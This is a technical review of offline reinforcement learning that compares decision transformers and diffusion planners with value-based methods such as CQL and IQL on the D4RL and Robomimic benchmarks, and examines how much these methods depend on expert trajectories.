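# Decision transformers and diffusion planners in offline reinforcement learning, and how far they depend on expert trajectories

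## Background on learning from recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that uses a fixed record of past behaviour to find a good way of acting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, adjusts itself and acts again. In the offline setting, the program has only the log of earlier actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give practical reasons for this approach in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unsafe, and a household robot would need a huge amount of practice to cope with every kitchen it might work in. Since 2021, two families of methods have treated the problem as prediction: decision transformers, which predict the next action from the history so far and the total reward the user asks for, and diffusion planners, which turn random noise into a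 complete plan.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, built a log for Lift, a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a small cube. They trained a controller by trial and error with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, and saved a copy every 600,000 steps. Each of the five copies then attempted the task 300 times. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, list the outcome as 244 out of 1,500 trajectories, apparently the number that ended with the cube in the air. The offline problem here is to produce a controller that lifts the cube reliably, using only those 1,500 attempts and without any practice.

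A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the gripper and the cube. An *action* is the command the arm receives at that moment. A *reward* is the number that follows the action, which on Lift is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, or episode, with its states, actions and rewards in order, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. The *behaviour policy* is the agent or mix of agents that produced the log. Here it is five controllers of very unequal skill, but it can also be a person or a planning program.

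An *expert trajectory* is one whose return is at or near the best achievable on the task, regardless of the skill of the operator or controller that produced it. A poor controller can produce one by chance, and not every trajectory from a skilled operator qualifies.

### Copying the record

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use a log. The learner takes a recorded state, outputs an action, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared distance between that action and the recorded one, averaged over the whole log. It ignores rewards, so it copies bad attempts along with good ones. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a cloned policy succeeded in about 65 per cent of Lift trials after training on the controllers' log, and in all of them after training on 200 demonstrations by one experienced human.

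Copying can fail even when the demonstrations are good. A cloned policy that makes one mistake may reach a state that is not in the log, where it has nothing to copy, and so make another. Levine and colleagues bound the number of mistakes, assuming that every recorded action is optimal and that the learner errs at a rate ε on the states in the log. The best possible bound for an episode of H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner could also collect correct labels for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. For a 150-step episode and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 22.5 and 0.15 mistakes. These are worst cases, and cloned policies often do much better, but they explain why small errors matter more in long tasks.

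### Values and the Bellman backup

The older route to a policy better than the log goes through a value function, which estimates the return still to come. V(s) gives the estimate for a state and Q(s, a) for a state and the action taken there. Dynamic programming computes these values from the end of the task towards the beginning. Its basic step, in the form that Q-learning uses, is the Bellman backup:

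Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions possible in s′. If the next state depends on chance, the formula averages over the possibilities. Most implementations also multiply the second term by a discount factor slightly below 1, which the following example omits.

Suppose the gripper hovers over the cube. Closing it earns a reward of 1 and leads to the state "cube held". The log contains two attempts that reached that state. In one, the arm then rose for a reward of 10, giving a return of 11. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the cube for a reward of 0, giving a return of 1. The backup starts at the last step, where raising the arm has value 10 and opening the gripper has value 0. One step earlier, closing the gripper has value 1 + max(10, 0) = 11, whereas averaging the two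 recorded returns would give 6. The backup values an action by its best recorded continuation, even if most recorded attempts did worse.

The maximum in that formula is a problem in offline learning. A neural network estimates a value for every action, including actions that nobody tried. Suppose it extrapolates badly and puts the value of twisting the wrist while holding the cube at 25. The value of closing the gripper becomes 1 + 25 = 26, and the next backup carries the error to the preceding state. Taking a maximum also selects for such errors, because it picks the highest estimate. An online learner would twist the wrist, earn nothing and revise its estimate, but an offline learner cannot. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) identifies the absence of this correction as a central reason why standard methods fail on fixed data.

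Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters overestimation by adding a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of actions the learned policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. If the penalty is strong enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. The method never uses the value of an unrecorded action. It penalises underestimates of a state's value more than overestimates, which pushes the estimate towards the upper end of the values of the actions recorded there. It then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. In the cube example, if the two continuations were equally common, the weight of 0.9 on underestimates that IQL uses for its hardest maze tasks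 would give "cube held" a value of 9, compared with a best recorded value of 10 and an average of 5.

With either method, a learner that cannot explore may have no way of finding a high reward if nothing in the log comes near one.

### The D4RL data

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two collections of simulated tasks. The first, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), pairs each log with a simulator, so researchers can train a policy on the log alone and then run it in the simulator to measure its performance.

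The locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have to move forward. Each *medium* set in D4RL contains a million steps recorded from a mediocre policy, a soft actor-critic agent whose training was stopped early. The *medium-replay* sets contain everything the agent did from the start of training until it reached that level, and are much smaller, at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The *medium-expert* sets mix equal amounts of expert and suboptimal behaviour and contain two million steps each.

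In Maze2D, a ball must reach a fixed goal in a maze. A planning program generated the data by steering the ball to a series of randomly chosen goals, so the data covers the corridors but was not collected to demonstrate the test route. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal. Its data comes from a learned walking policy that followed the planner's waypoints. The "diverse" datasets use random starts and goals, while the "play" datasets use hand-picked locations that may not include the test goal.

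Kitchen contains human demonstrations of a robot arm handling a microwave, a kettle, cabinets and other household items. In the *complete* set, the demonstrators carry out all the required subtasks in order. The *partial* set is less directed, but some of its trajectories solve the whole task, while none in the *mixed* set do.

D4RL reports results on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

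A random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. On Hopper, the reference expert earns a return of about 3,234, and a cloned policy that earned 923.5 scored 29.0. The "expert" differs by task. It is a soft actor-critic agent for locomotion, the hand-designed controller that collected the data for Maze2D, and an estimate of the maximum possible score for AntMaze and Kitchen. A score above 100 on Maze2D therefore means only that a policy beat that controller.

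D4RL is still the default benchmark, according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), though its original files depend on software that nobody maintains. Younis and colleagues regenerated many of the datasets on current simulators, and some scores changed substantially. Behaviour cloning scored 0.0 on AntMaze's medium-sized "play" maze in the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, but 36.7 on the regenerated version. Younis and colleagues attribute such gaps to a different maze implementation and new planner runs. They also report the best checkpoint of each training run, which raises every method's scores. Their separate new locomotion datasets use stronger experts, with returns 1.34 times those of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 requires a higher return. Because of these differences, old and new scores should not be ranked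 together.

### The Robomimic data

Robomimic, which includes the Lift log, covers robot manipulation and groups its data by who operated the robot. One experienced operator recorded the *proficient-human* sets, with 200 demonstrations for most tasks. Six people recorded the *multi-human* sets, normally with 50 demonstrations each. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. They steered the simulated arms with smartphones while watching a video stream. Researchers still use these sets. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), a paper on a newer policy model, tests on three of them.

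The difference in human skill shows mainly in speed. On the Lift task, the inexperienced pair of demonstrators took 145 steps on average and the better pair took 72. When the reward depends only on success, a slow success earns the same return as a quick one, so return alone is not enough to identify which demonstrators a learner should imitate.

The *machine-generated* sets come from saved copies of a learning controller, as described for Lift. They exist for only one other task, Can, in which the arm moves a drink can to a bin, because the online algorithm could not solve the rest. Can has 13 saved copies and 3,900 trajectories. Most copies across the two tasks never succeeded, while the last few succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, report 300 trajectories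 for these sets, but each copy produced that many.

### Three senses of "expert data"

Saying that a method "needs expert data" can mean different things. It may mean that most of the trajectories must be expert, in which case simply copying the data would be a strong alternative. It may mean that the log must contain some expert trajectories, which the method has to pick out. Or the log may contain good behaviour only in pieces. For example, one trajectory may run from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. The method then has to join the pieces, which researchers call stitching.

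| Where the good behaviour lies | Data sets |
|---|---|
| In most trajectories | Robomimic proficient-human; Kitchen complete; Robomimic multi-human, if success alone counts |
| In some trajectories | D4RL medium-expert; Robomimic machine-generated; Kitchen partial |
| Mostly or only in pieces | Kitchen mixed; the medium and large AntMaze sets, with very few or no near-optimal trajectories |

The medium and medium-replay locomotion datasets fit this scheme badly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the locomotion data as containing a significant fraction of near-optimal trajectories. That is true of medium-expert by construction, but the other two come from agents whose training stopped well short of expert level, though some of their attempts are better than others. In the same paper's results for Hopper medium-replay, cloning all the trajectories scored 18.1, while cloning only the tenth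 with the highest returns scored 75.9. This suggests, indirectly, that the dataset contains some good trajectories and few, if any, expert ones. A method that succeeds on such data does not need mostly expert trajectories, but it may still need some good ones.

Bellman backups can in principle make use of all of these logs, but they risk overestimating the value of actions that nobody tried. Decision transformers and diffusion planners, in their basic forms, avoid that risk by predicting recorded behaviour instead. The question is whether prediction alone can produce good behaviour when expert trajectories are rare or missing, or whether it then needs the value estimates it was meant to replace.

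## The case for predicting actions from a target return

A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the logged action from the state and the return that followed. Every trajectory is then valid training data, including the failures, because a poor trajectory is still a correct example of how to earn a poor return. At test time, the user specifies a high return, and the policy produces the actions that went with high returns in the log.

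### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed using the desired reward as an input instead of predicting rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The approach, first called upside-down reinforcement learning, takes the desired reward and the time available and outputs an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) published the companion experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*.

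Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method at the same time, and their derivation makes it clear where any improvement comes from. They look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose trajectories stay statistically close to the behaviour policy's. Let p(τ, Z) be the probability that the behaviour policy produces trajectory τ with return Z. The solution is

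p\*(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) × exp(Z / β)

where a smaller β allows a larger departure from the log. Because p(τ, Z) = p(τ | Z) × p(Z), this separates into two parts:

p\*(τ | Z) ∝ p(τ | Z)

p\*(Z) ∝ p(Z) × exp(Z / β)

Among trajectories with the same return, the new policy keeps the same proportions as the log. It improves only by aiming for high returns more often. Suppose 60 per cent of the trajectories earned 0, 30 per cent earned 5 and 10 per cent earned 10. With β = 5, the proportions become 28, 38 and 34 per cent, and the average return rises from 2.5 to 5.3, provided the policy achieves the returns it aims for. A return of 15, which is not in the log, still has a probability of zero. The derivation covers only returns in the log. Achieving higher returns depends on how the network generalises, and Kumar, Peng and Levine concede that this may or may not work.

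Most of their experiments were online, but they also trained on fixed logs of a million steps from a mediocre, partly trained policy. On these logs, conditioning on the return did about as well as behaviour cloning. A variant that used a learned value function did better than the policy that had produced the data. It conditioned on the *advantage*, which is the return that followed an action minus the value function's estimate for the state.

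### How the decision transformer learns

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, kept the conditioning on returns and changed the network. They used a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which takes in a stretch of history instead of a single state. They rewrote each trajectory as a sequence of three repeating items:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

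R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. "Decision Transformer" uses it instead of the raw reward because the action has to depend on future rewards. In the earlier cube example, the return-to-go at "cube held" was 10 in the attempt where the arm rose and 0 in the one where the gripper opened. In behaviour cloning, these attempts are contradictory examples for the same state, but a model that also receives the return-to-go can distinguish them.

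The network takes the last K steps as input, with one token each for the return, state and action at every step. The locomotion tasks use K = 20, which gives 60 tokens, each a vector of 128 numbers. Separate linear layers convert returns, states and actions into these tokens, except that images pass through a convolutional network instead. The model also learns a vector for each time step of the episode and adds it to all three tokens of that step, whereas a language model gives every token its own position.

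Inside the transformer, each token i produces a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ (a vector, unrelated to a value function). The attention layer outputs a weighted average of the values:

zᵢ = Σ over j ≤ i of wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ)

The softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so a token draws most from the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. The restriction j ≤ i is the causal mask. Without it the task would be trivial, because the correct action is the next token after the state.

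The model predicts aₜ from its output at the state token sₜ. By that point it has received the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier history, but not the action. For continuous actions, training minimises the squared error

L = (1/K) Σₜ ‖aₜ − f(history, R̂ₜ, sₜ)‖²

and for discrete actions, such as joystick moves, it uses cross-entropy. Only actions enter the loss. Chen and colleagues report that training the model to predict states or returns as well did not improve performance. Without the return tokens, the method would be behaviour cloning with a memory.

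### Acting towards a target

At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the user sets the initial return-to-go. If the target is 10, the model receives (10, s₁) and outputs an action a₁. The simulator carries out the action and gives a reward of 2, which reduces the target to 8. The model then receives (10, s₁, a₁, 8, s₂) and outputs a₂. That action gets a reward of 3, so the next target is 5 and the next input is (10, s₁, a₁, 8, s₂, a₂, 5, s₃). The loop continues until the episode ends, keeping only the K most recent steps in the input.

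The subtraction only tracks how much return is left to earn. If the first action had earned nothing, the target would still be 10, with one fewer step to reach it, whether or not 10 was still possible. The method does not search over alternatives or check the plan.

The user therefore has to choose the target well. Chen and colleagues set it at 3,600 for Hopper, about 11 per cent more than the reference expert earns, and at 5,000 for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah they found that a target of about half the expert's performance worked better, which they attribute to the lower returns in that data. These choices depend on information from outside the log, because someone has to know what an expert earns and run the policy to find that half works better.

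Given a low target, the model imitates mediocre trajectories. If the target is higher than any return in the data, the model has no example to follow. It may act as it would for the highest return in the data, extrapolate to something better, or choose worse actions. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that the achieved return followed it closely on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On the Atari game Seaquest, they report returns above the highest in the dataset and take this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

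The decision transformer's high score on Seaquest does not prove that asking for a higher return produced one. The target return of 1,450 was about five times the dataset's maximum, which puts that maximum near 290. The decision transformer averaged 1,129, but behaviour cloning, which receives no target, averaged 969. Either the dataset's returns and the test scores are on different scales, or behaviour cloning also exceeded the dataset's maximum.

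Later work is less confident that the model achieves the return the user requests. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) starts from the premise that the original design cannot align the actual return with the target, and changes the architecture to reduce the gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, warn that targets can be too high as well as too low, but they use 7,200 for Hopper, more than twice the reference expert's return. Subtracting the rewards received from such a target never brings the remainder near zero, so the target works less as a forecast than as a general instruction to do well. Other methods use a network to choose the target. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes one that takes its targets from value functions trained with IQL, and another that learns to predict a return near the top of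 the recorded range.

### The argument against Bellman backups

Chen and colleagues presented the decision transformer as a possible replacement for conventional reinforcement learning, arguing mainly that it avoids bootstrapping and discounting. Q-learning trains its estimates on targets that contain other estimates, a practice called *bootstrapping*, which can make training unstable when combined with neural networks and data from another policy. A decision transformer's training targets are recorded actions, and its return inputs are sums of rewards actually received, so an error in one prediction never becomes the training target for another. Discount factors can make a policy short-sighted, and the method doesn't need one.

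They also conjecture that a decision transformer does not need pessimism, the deliberate lowering of value estimates on which CQL relies, because it does not maximise a learned function. This holds for the training procedure, but asking for an unrealistically high return can also take the model outside its data, and the method has no built-in protection against that.

*Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* also argues that attention can link a distant cause directly to its effect. An attention layer can connect step 3 to step 90 in one operation, whereas Bellman backups have to pass the information through every step in between. The paper therefore claims that the decision transformer tolerates delayed rewards better than Q-learning.

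### Why delayed reward hurts Q-learning

If an episode has 100 steps, its only reward is 1 at the end, and all values start at zero, the first round of backups changes only the value of the last step. The second round changes the value of the step before it, and the value of the first action doesn't change until the hundredth round. Each round also adds the network's approximation error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is worth 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 at the first step, so an error of that size can hide the difference between a useful first action and a useless one.

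However, value learning can still work when rewards are delayed. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze with a reward only at the goal, using a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A method that evaluates the behaviour policy and then improves on it only once learned values that faded to almost nothing far from the goal. IQL, which repeats its backups, recovered values close to the correct ones. In their comparison on AntMaze, which also gives a reward only at the goal, IQL scored 71.2 on the medium-sized "play" maze and the decision transformer scored 0.0.

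A different problem arises when rewards are delayed until the end of an episode. Chen and colleagues did this with Hopper, which normally gives a reward at every step, by giving the whole return at the final step. A Bellman backup requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, but here it depends on the entire episode. Suppose two episodes with returns of 3,000 and 1,000 end with the same state and action. The backup gives that final step the average, 2,000, and passes the same value back along both episodes, which erases the difference between them. Return-to-go preserves the difference because every step carries the total of its own episode.

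In their results, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0 on medium-expert, from 58.0 to 5.2 on medium and from 48.6 to 2.0 on medium-replay. The decision transformer's score barely changed on medium-expert (107.6 to 107.3) and fell by a few points on the other two, to 60.7 on medium and 78.5 on medium-replay.

CQL's collapse did not recur when Bhargava and colleagues ran a sparse-reward version of Hopper medium. CQL scored 73.9 and the decision transformer 69.8, although CQL's results varied much more between runs. CQL may have held up because its penalty favours recorded actions, which can keep it close to behaviour cloning even when the reward is uninformative. Behaviour cloning scored 64.4 on the same task. The decision transformer led on nearly all of their other sparse-reward tasks, so its tolerance of delayed reward looks real, but CQL's near-zero scores are probably not typical.

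### Learning from random behaviour

Two of the experiments by Chen and colleagues used data from agents that moved at random, so these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether the method needs expert trajectories.

In the first, the task was to find the shortest path to a goal on a graph with 20 nodes. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step until it arrived, so the shortest path had the highest return. The log contained 1,000 random walks of 10 steps. Here the model also predicted returns-to-go, and the researchers multiplied its predicted probabilities by (11 − k)¹⁰ for a path of k steps, which favours short paths. This raises the odds of a two-step path over a four-step path by a factor of (9/7)¹⁰, or about 12. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible.

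The log could still contain expert trajectories even though nobody demonstrated the task. It held 10,000 moves on 20 nodes, an average of 500 per node, so random walks would often include a shortest path by accident. Chen and colleagues found that 15.8 per cent of the generated paths were new combinations of recorded segments. The rest were already in the log. The experiment demonstrates some stitching in a small, fixed graph, with the help of a weighting that Chen and colleagues did not use in their other experiments.

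The second task, Key-to-Door, tests credit assignment over a long delay. The agent starts in a room with a key, then moves through an empty room to a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The log again came from random actions, and at each step the model received the whole episode up to that point as input.

| Method | Success after 1,000 random trajectories | Success after 10,000 |
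|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Cloning successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

CQL hardly improved with ten times as much data, which suggests that its difficulty was in linking the reward to the earlier step of picking up the key. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the decision transformer that predicted the return as well as the actions. Its estimate of success changed over the course of the episode, and its attention was concentrated on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

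Attention to those steps does not explain the success rate, though, because cloning only the successful episodes, a form of filtered behaviour cloning, worked equally well without any return tokens. Both methods use knowledge of how each episode ended. The decision transformer did not need mostly expert data on Key-to-Door, but it did have some expert trajectories to learn from. The random agent's 3.1 per cent success rate implies about 310 successes among 10,000 trajectories, and these count as expert trajectories because success earns the maximum return.

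### Atari and the value of history

For each Atari game, Chen and colleagues used 1 per cent of the steps an online agent took while learning it (500,000 of 50 million). They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Decision transformer, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
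| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The Decision Transformer paper describes its method as competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games. On Qbert, the method reached about a seventh of CQL's score and did no better than behaviour cloning, so the return tokens added nothing there. Its lead on Breakout is uncertain because the score varied by 97.5 points across only three runs. CQL has the higher average over the four games, at 107 against 98.

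The last column comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to measure how much it contributes. With K = 1, the model receives only the current return-to-go and state, much as in the method of Kumar, Peng and Levine. Performance fell sharply on every game except Qbert, although each Atari state already includes several recent frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that the log mixes the behaviour of many policies, and that the history helps the model identify which one it is continuing. That would make a long context most useful on mixed data. Not every task requires one, as Omori and colleagues ran the decision transformer with K = 1 on the Robomimic tasks and K = 20 on D4RL.

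### The D4RL comparison and its error

The best-known result in the 2021 paper is an average score of 74.7 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL. Later papers often report 77.6 for CQL on what appear to be the same datasets, but the difference between CQL's two scores comes from the data.

Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from its original paper, which used version 0 of the D4RL datasets, but trained their own model on version 2. According to D4RL's release notes, version 2 fixed Hopper's performance, among other things. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out the mismatch within months and ran CQL on version 2.

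| Dataset | Decision transformer (v2) | CQL as listed in 2021 (v0) | CQL rerun (v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.6 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Hopper medium | 67.6 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Walker2d medium | 74.0 | 79.2 | 72.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 82.7 | 48.6 | 95.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 66.6 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 86.8 | 62.4 | 91.6 |
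| Hopper medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.0 | 105.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.1 | 98.7 | 108.8 |
| Average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 77.6 |

On matching data, the decision transformer's 10.8-point lead becomes a 2.9-point deficit, and it is ahead on three of the nine datasets. Almost all of this change comes from the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d and the medium-expert dataset for HalfCheetah.

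The claim that the decision transformer outperformed the best value-based method on these tasks is therefore unsupported. Still, it came within three points of CQL when trained only to predict actions, without any Bellman backups, which few people would have taken for granted in 2021. Kostrikov and colleagues list 960 minutes of training for the decision transformer and 80 for CQL, although they had rewritten CQL in faster software and used the original code for the decision transformer.

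The mismatch has persisted in the literature. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warned about it, and *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) attributed conflicting results across the field to mixed dataset versions. Yet Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still label the old CQL scores as version 2 in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, the same group reports an average of 80.6 for CQL. Any claim to have beaten CQL on these tasks needs to be checked for which CQL figure it uses.

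### How the return should enter the network

In the original design, the return-to-go is a single number among state and action vectors that carry far more information, and the network can ignore it. Kumar, Peng and Levine had already encountered this problem in 2019. They found that multiplying a learned encoding of the target into each layer made it harder to ignore and gave better results than appending the target to the state. Research in 2026 has returned to this problem.

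*Decoupling Return-to-Go* argues that most of the return tokens are redundant. In the example above, the model received the targets 10, 8 and 5. Given the last one, the other two add only the information that the earlier rewards were 2 and 3. If the states and actions already determine everything relevant about the situation, past rewards have no bearing on the next action. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the return tokens, ran the transformer on states and actions alone, and brought in the latest return-to-go just before the action prediction:

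output = γ(R̂ₜ) × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + β(R̂ₜ)

Here x is the transformer's output vector, and γ and β are learned functions that rescale and shift it according to the target. The technique, adaptive layer normalisation, comes from image generation.

Their average on the nine locomotion datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Nearly half the gain came from Hopper medium, which rose from 68.3 to 99.4, while HalfCheetah medium rose only from 42.5 to 43.0. The model did no better than the original on the puzzle game 2048, where chance plays a large part.

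The gain seems to depend on giving the current target a direct influence on the action, which is close to what the 2019 experiments had found. Wang and colleagues attribute it instead to removing redundant tokens that scattered the model's attention. But in their ablation, when they kept the original architecture and only masked the old returns, the score on Hopper medium was 69.1, almost the same as before.

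*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* extends the idea under the name SlimDT and compares several places and ways to inject the return. Dropping a third of the tokens reduces the theoretical computation for attention to four-ninths, since it grows with the square of the sequence length. The best design depended on the task. Adaptive normalisation after the transformer worked best for locomotion but failed on Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand uses a pen, a hammer and a door. There, Wang and colleagues got their best results from attention between the whole sequence of returns and the sequence of states. They reason that small changes of state on Adroit can cause large jumps in reward, so past rewards give the model useful information about what has happened. This limits the earlier argument that old returns are redundant.

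SlimDT's headline average on Adroit is 53.1, against 32.2 for the decision transformer, but that figure uses the best variant for each dataset. Choosing a variant for each task again requires trial runs in the simulator. The best single variant averages 48.3, which is still a large gain.

Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, question whether a return is the right input. Quite different movements can earn the same total, so the return alone doesn't determine which behaviour the model should produce. Their model instead predicts a compressed description of the coming steps from the history and uses it to steer the action, again through adaptive normalisation. It can therefore learn from logs without rewards. But the prediction reflects what usually comes next, whether or not the outcome is good. To adapt the policy to a particular reward, Ni and colleagues train it further online with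 a critic, a learned estimate of the value of each action.

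## The case for planning by generating whole trajectories

A decision transformer outputs an action without predicting where that action will lead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which also predicts the states and rewards that follow. The model sorts the values in a trajectory into bins and predicts them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Each time step consists of the state dimensions, the action dimensions, the reward and the return-to-go, so HalfCheetah, with 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, takes 25 tokens per step. The model chooses actions by beam search, extending several candidate futures in parallel and keeping the best few at each step. It samples candidates that are likely given the logged data and ranks them by their predicted rewards plus the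 predicted return-to-go. The better of two variants averaged 78.9 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, slightly above CQL's 77.6, but choosing one action could take several seconds.

### Why generate all the steps at once

The Trajectory Transformer generates a trajectory in time order, but the right choice now often depends on where the plan has to end. If a ball at a fork in a maze has to reach a goal 200 steps away, whether it should go left or right depends on that goal. The planner therefore needs p(s₁ | s₀, s_T), the distribution of the next state given both the current state and the final one. A model that generates s₁ first must either receive the goal as an extra input, as the Trajectory Transformer does, or generate many futures and discard those that end elsewhere.

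*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduces Diffuser, a model that generates all the steps of a plan together. It starts from an array of random numbers and gradually removes noise until the array becomes a plan. Early and late parts of the plan can influence each other throughout this process, and the user can fix a state anywhere in the plan without retraining the model.

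Janner and colleagues also criticise older planners, which learn to predict one step ahead and then search for actions that score well under those predictions. Errors accumulate over a long plan. The search also tends to find action sequences that exploit the model's errors, much as the maximum in a Bellman backup picks out overestimated actions. With Diffuser, planning is almost the same as sampling from the model, which keeps plans close to recorded behaviour. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a predictive model inside a conventional planner, it did no better than random. They take this to suggest that Diffuser's strength comes from learning to model and plan together rather than from more accurate prediction.

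### How Diffuser learns

Diffuser represents a plan as an array with one column per time step:

s₀ s₁ s₂ … s_T

a₀ a₁ a₂ … a_T

The model treats actions as extra dimensions of the state. For HalfCheetah, each column holds 23 numbers, and locomotion plans are 32 steps long, so a plan has 736 numbers.

Training starts with a stretch of a recorded trajectory, τ⁰. The training program picks a noise level i at random, draws an array ε of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and mixes the two:

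τⁱ = √ᾱᵢ × τ⁰ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) × ε

The constant ᾱᵢ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the trajectory remains. If a recorded position is 2.0, ᾱᵢ is 0.64 and the random number is 0.5, the noisy position is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. The network receives the whole noisy array and the noise level, and has to output the noise. Training minimises the average squared error

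L = ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. To estimate the noise well, the network has to learn what trajectories look like. It might learn, for example, that a position usually lies between the positions just before and after it. Rewards do not appear in this loss, so a clumsy stretch of behaviour counts as much as an expert one.

To generate a plan, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses the network's noise estimate to compute the mean μ of a slightly cleaner plan, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Diffuser repeats this step 20 times for locomotion and 100 for block stacking.

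The network consists mainly of temporal convolutions, small filters that slide along the time axis, so in one denoising step each part of the plan depends only on nearby time steps. Janner and colleagues argue that repeated local corrections make the whole plan coherent and let the model combine familiar pieces in new ways. The convolutional design also allows plans of different lengths, set only by the size of the initial noise array. Janner and colleagues used 128 steps in the smallest maze and 384 in the largest.

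Later results cast doubt on the importance of local filters. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models. A transformer, which can relate distant steps directly, beat the convolutional network on eight of nine tasks. On Kitchen, it attended more to distant steps than to nearby ones.

### Steering a plan towards a high return

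Without further instructions, Diffuser generates the kind of behaviour found in the log. To get something better, Janner and colleagues sample from an altered distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) × h(τ)

Here p(τ) is the learned probability of a trajectory, and h(τ) is larger for trajectories the user prefers. For reward tasks, h(τ) is the exponential of the total reward. This is the exponential weighting that Kumar, Peng and Levine used to choose target returns, but with β set to 1 and applied to the plan. Again, a trajectory with zero probability under p still has zero probability after weighting. Because p and h are separate, one trained model can serve several tasks with different choices of h.

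Sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so Diffuser approximates it with *classifier guidance*, a technique from image generation. A second network, the return predictor J, learns to estimate a trajectory's total discounted reward from a noisy version of it. Its gradient, ∇J, gives the direction in which each number in the plan would have to change to raise the predicted return. Each denoising step then draws the next plan from a normal distribution with a shifted mean:

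τⁱ⁻¹ ~ N(μ + αΣ∇J(μ), Σ)

Σ is the variance of the noise at that step, and α sets the strength of the guidance.

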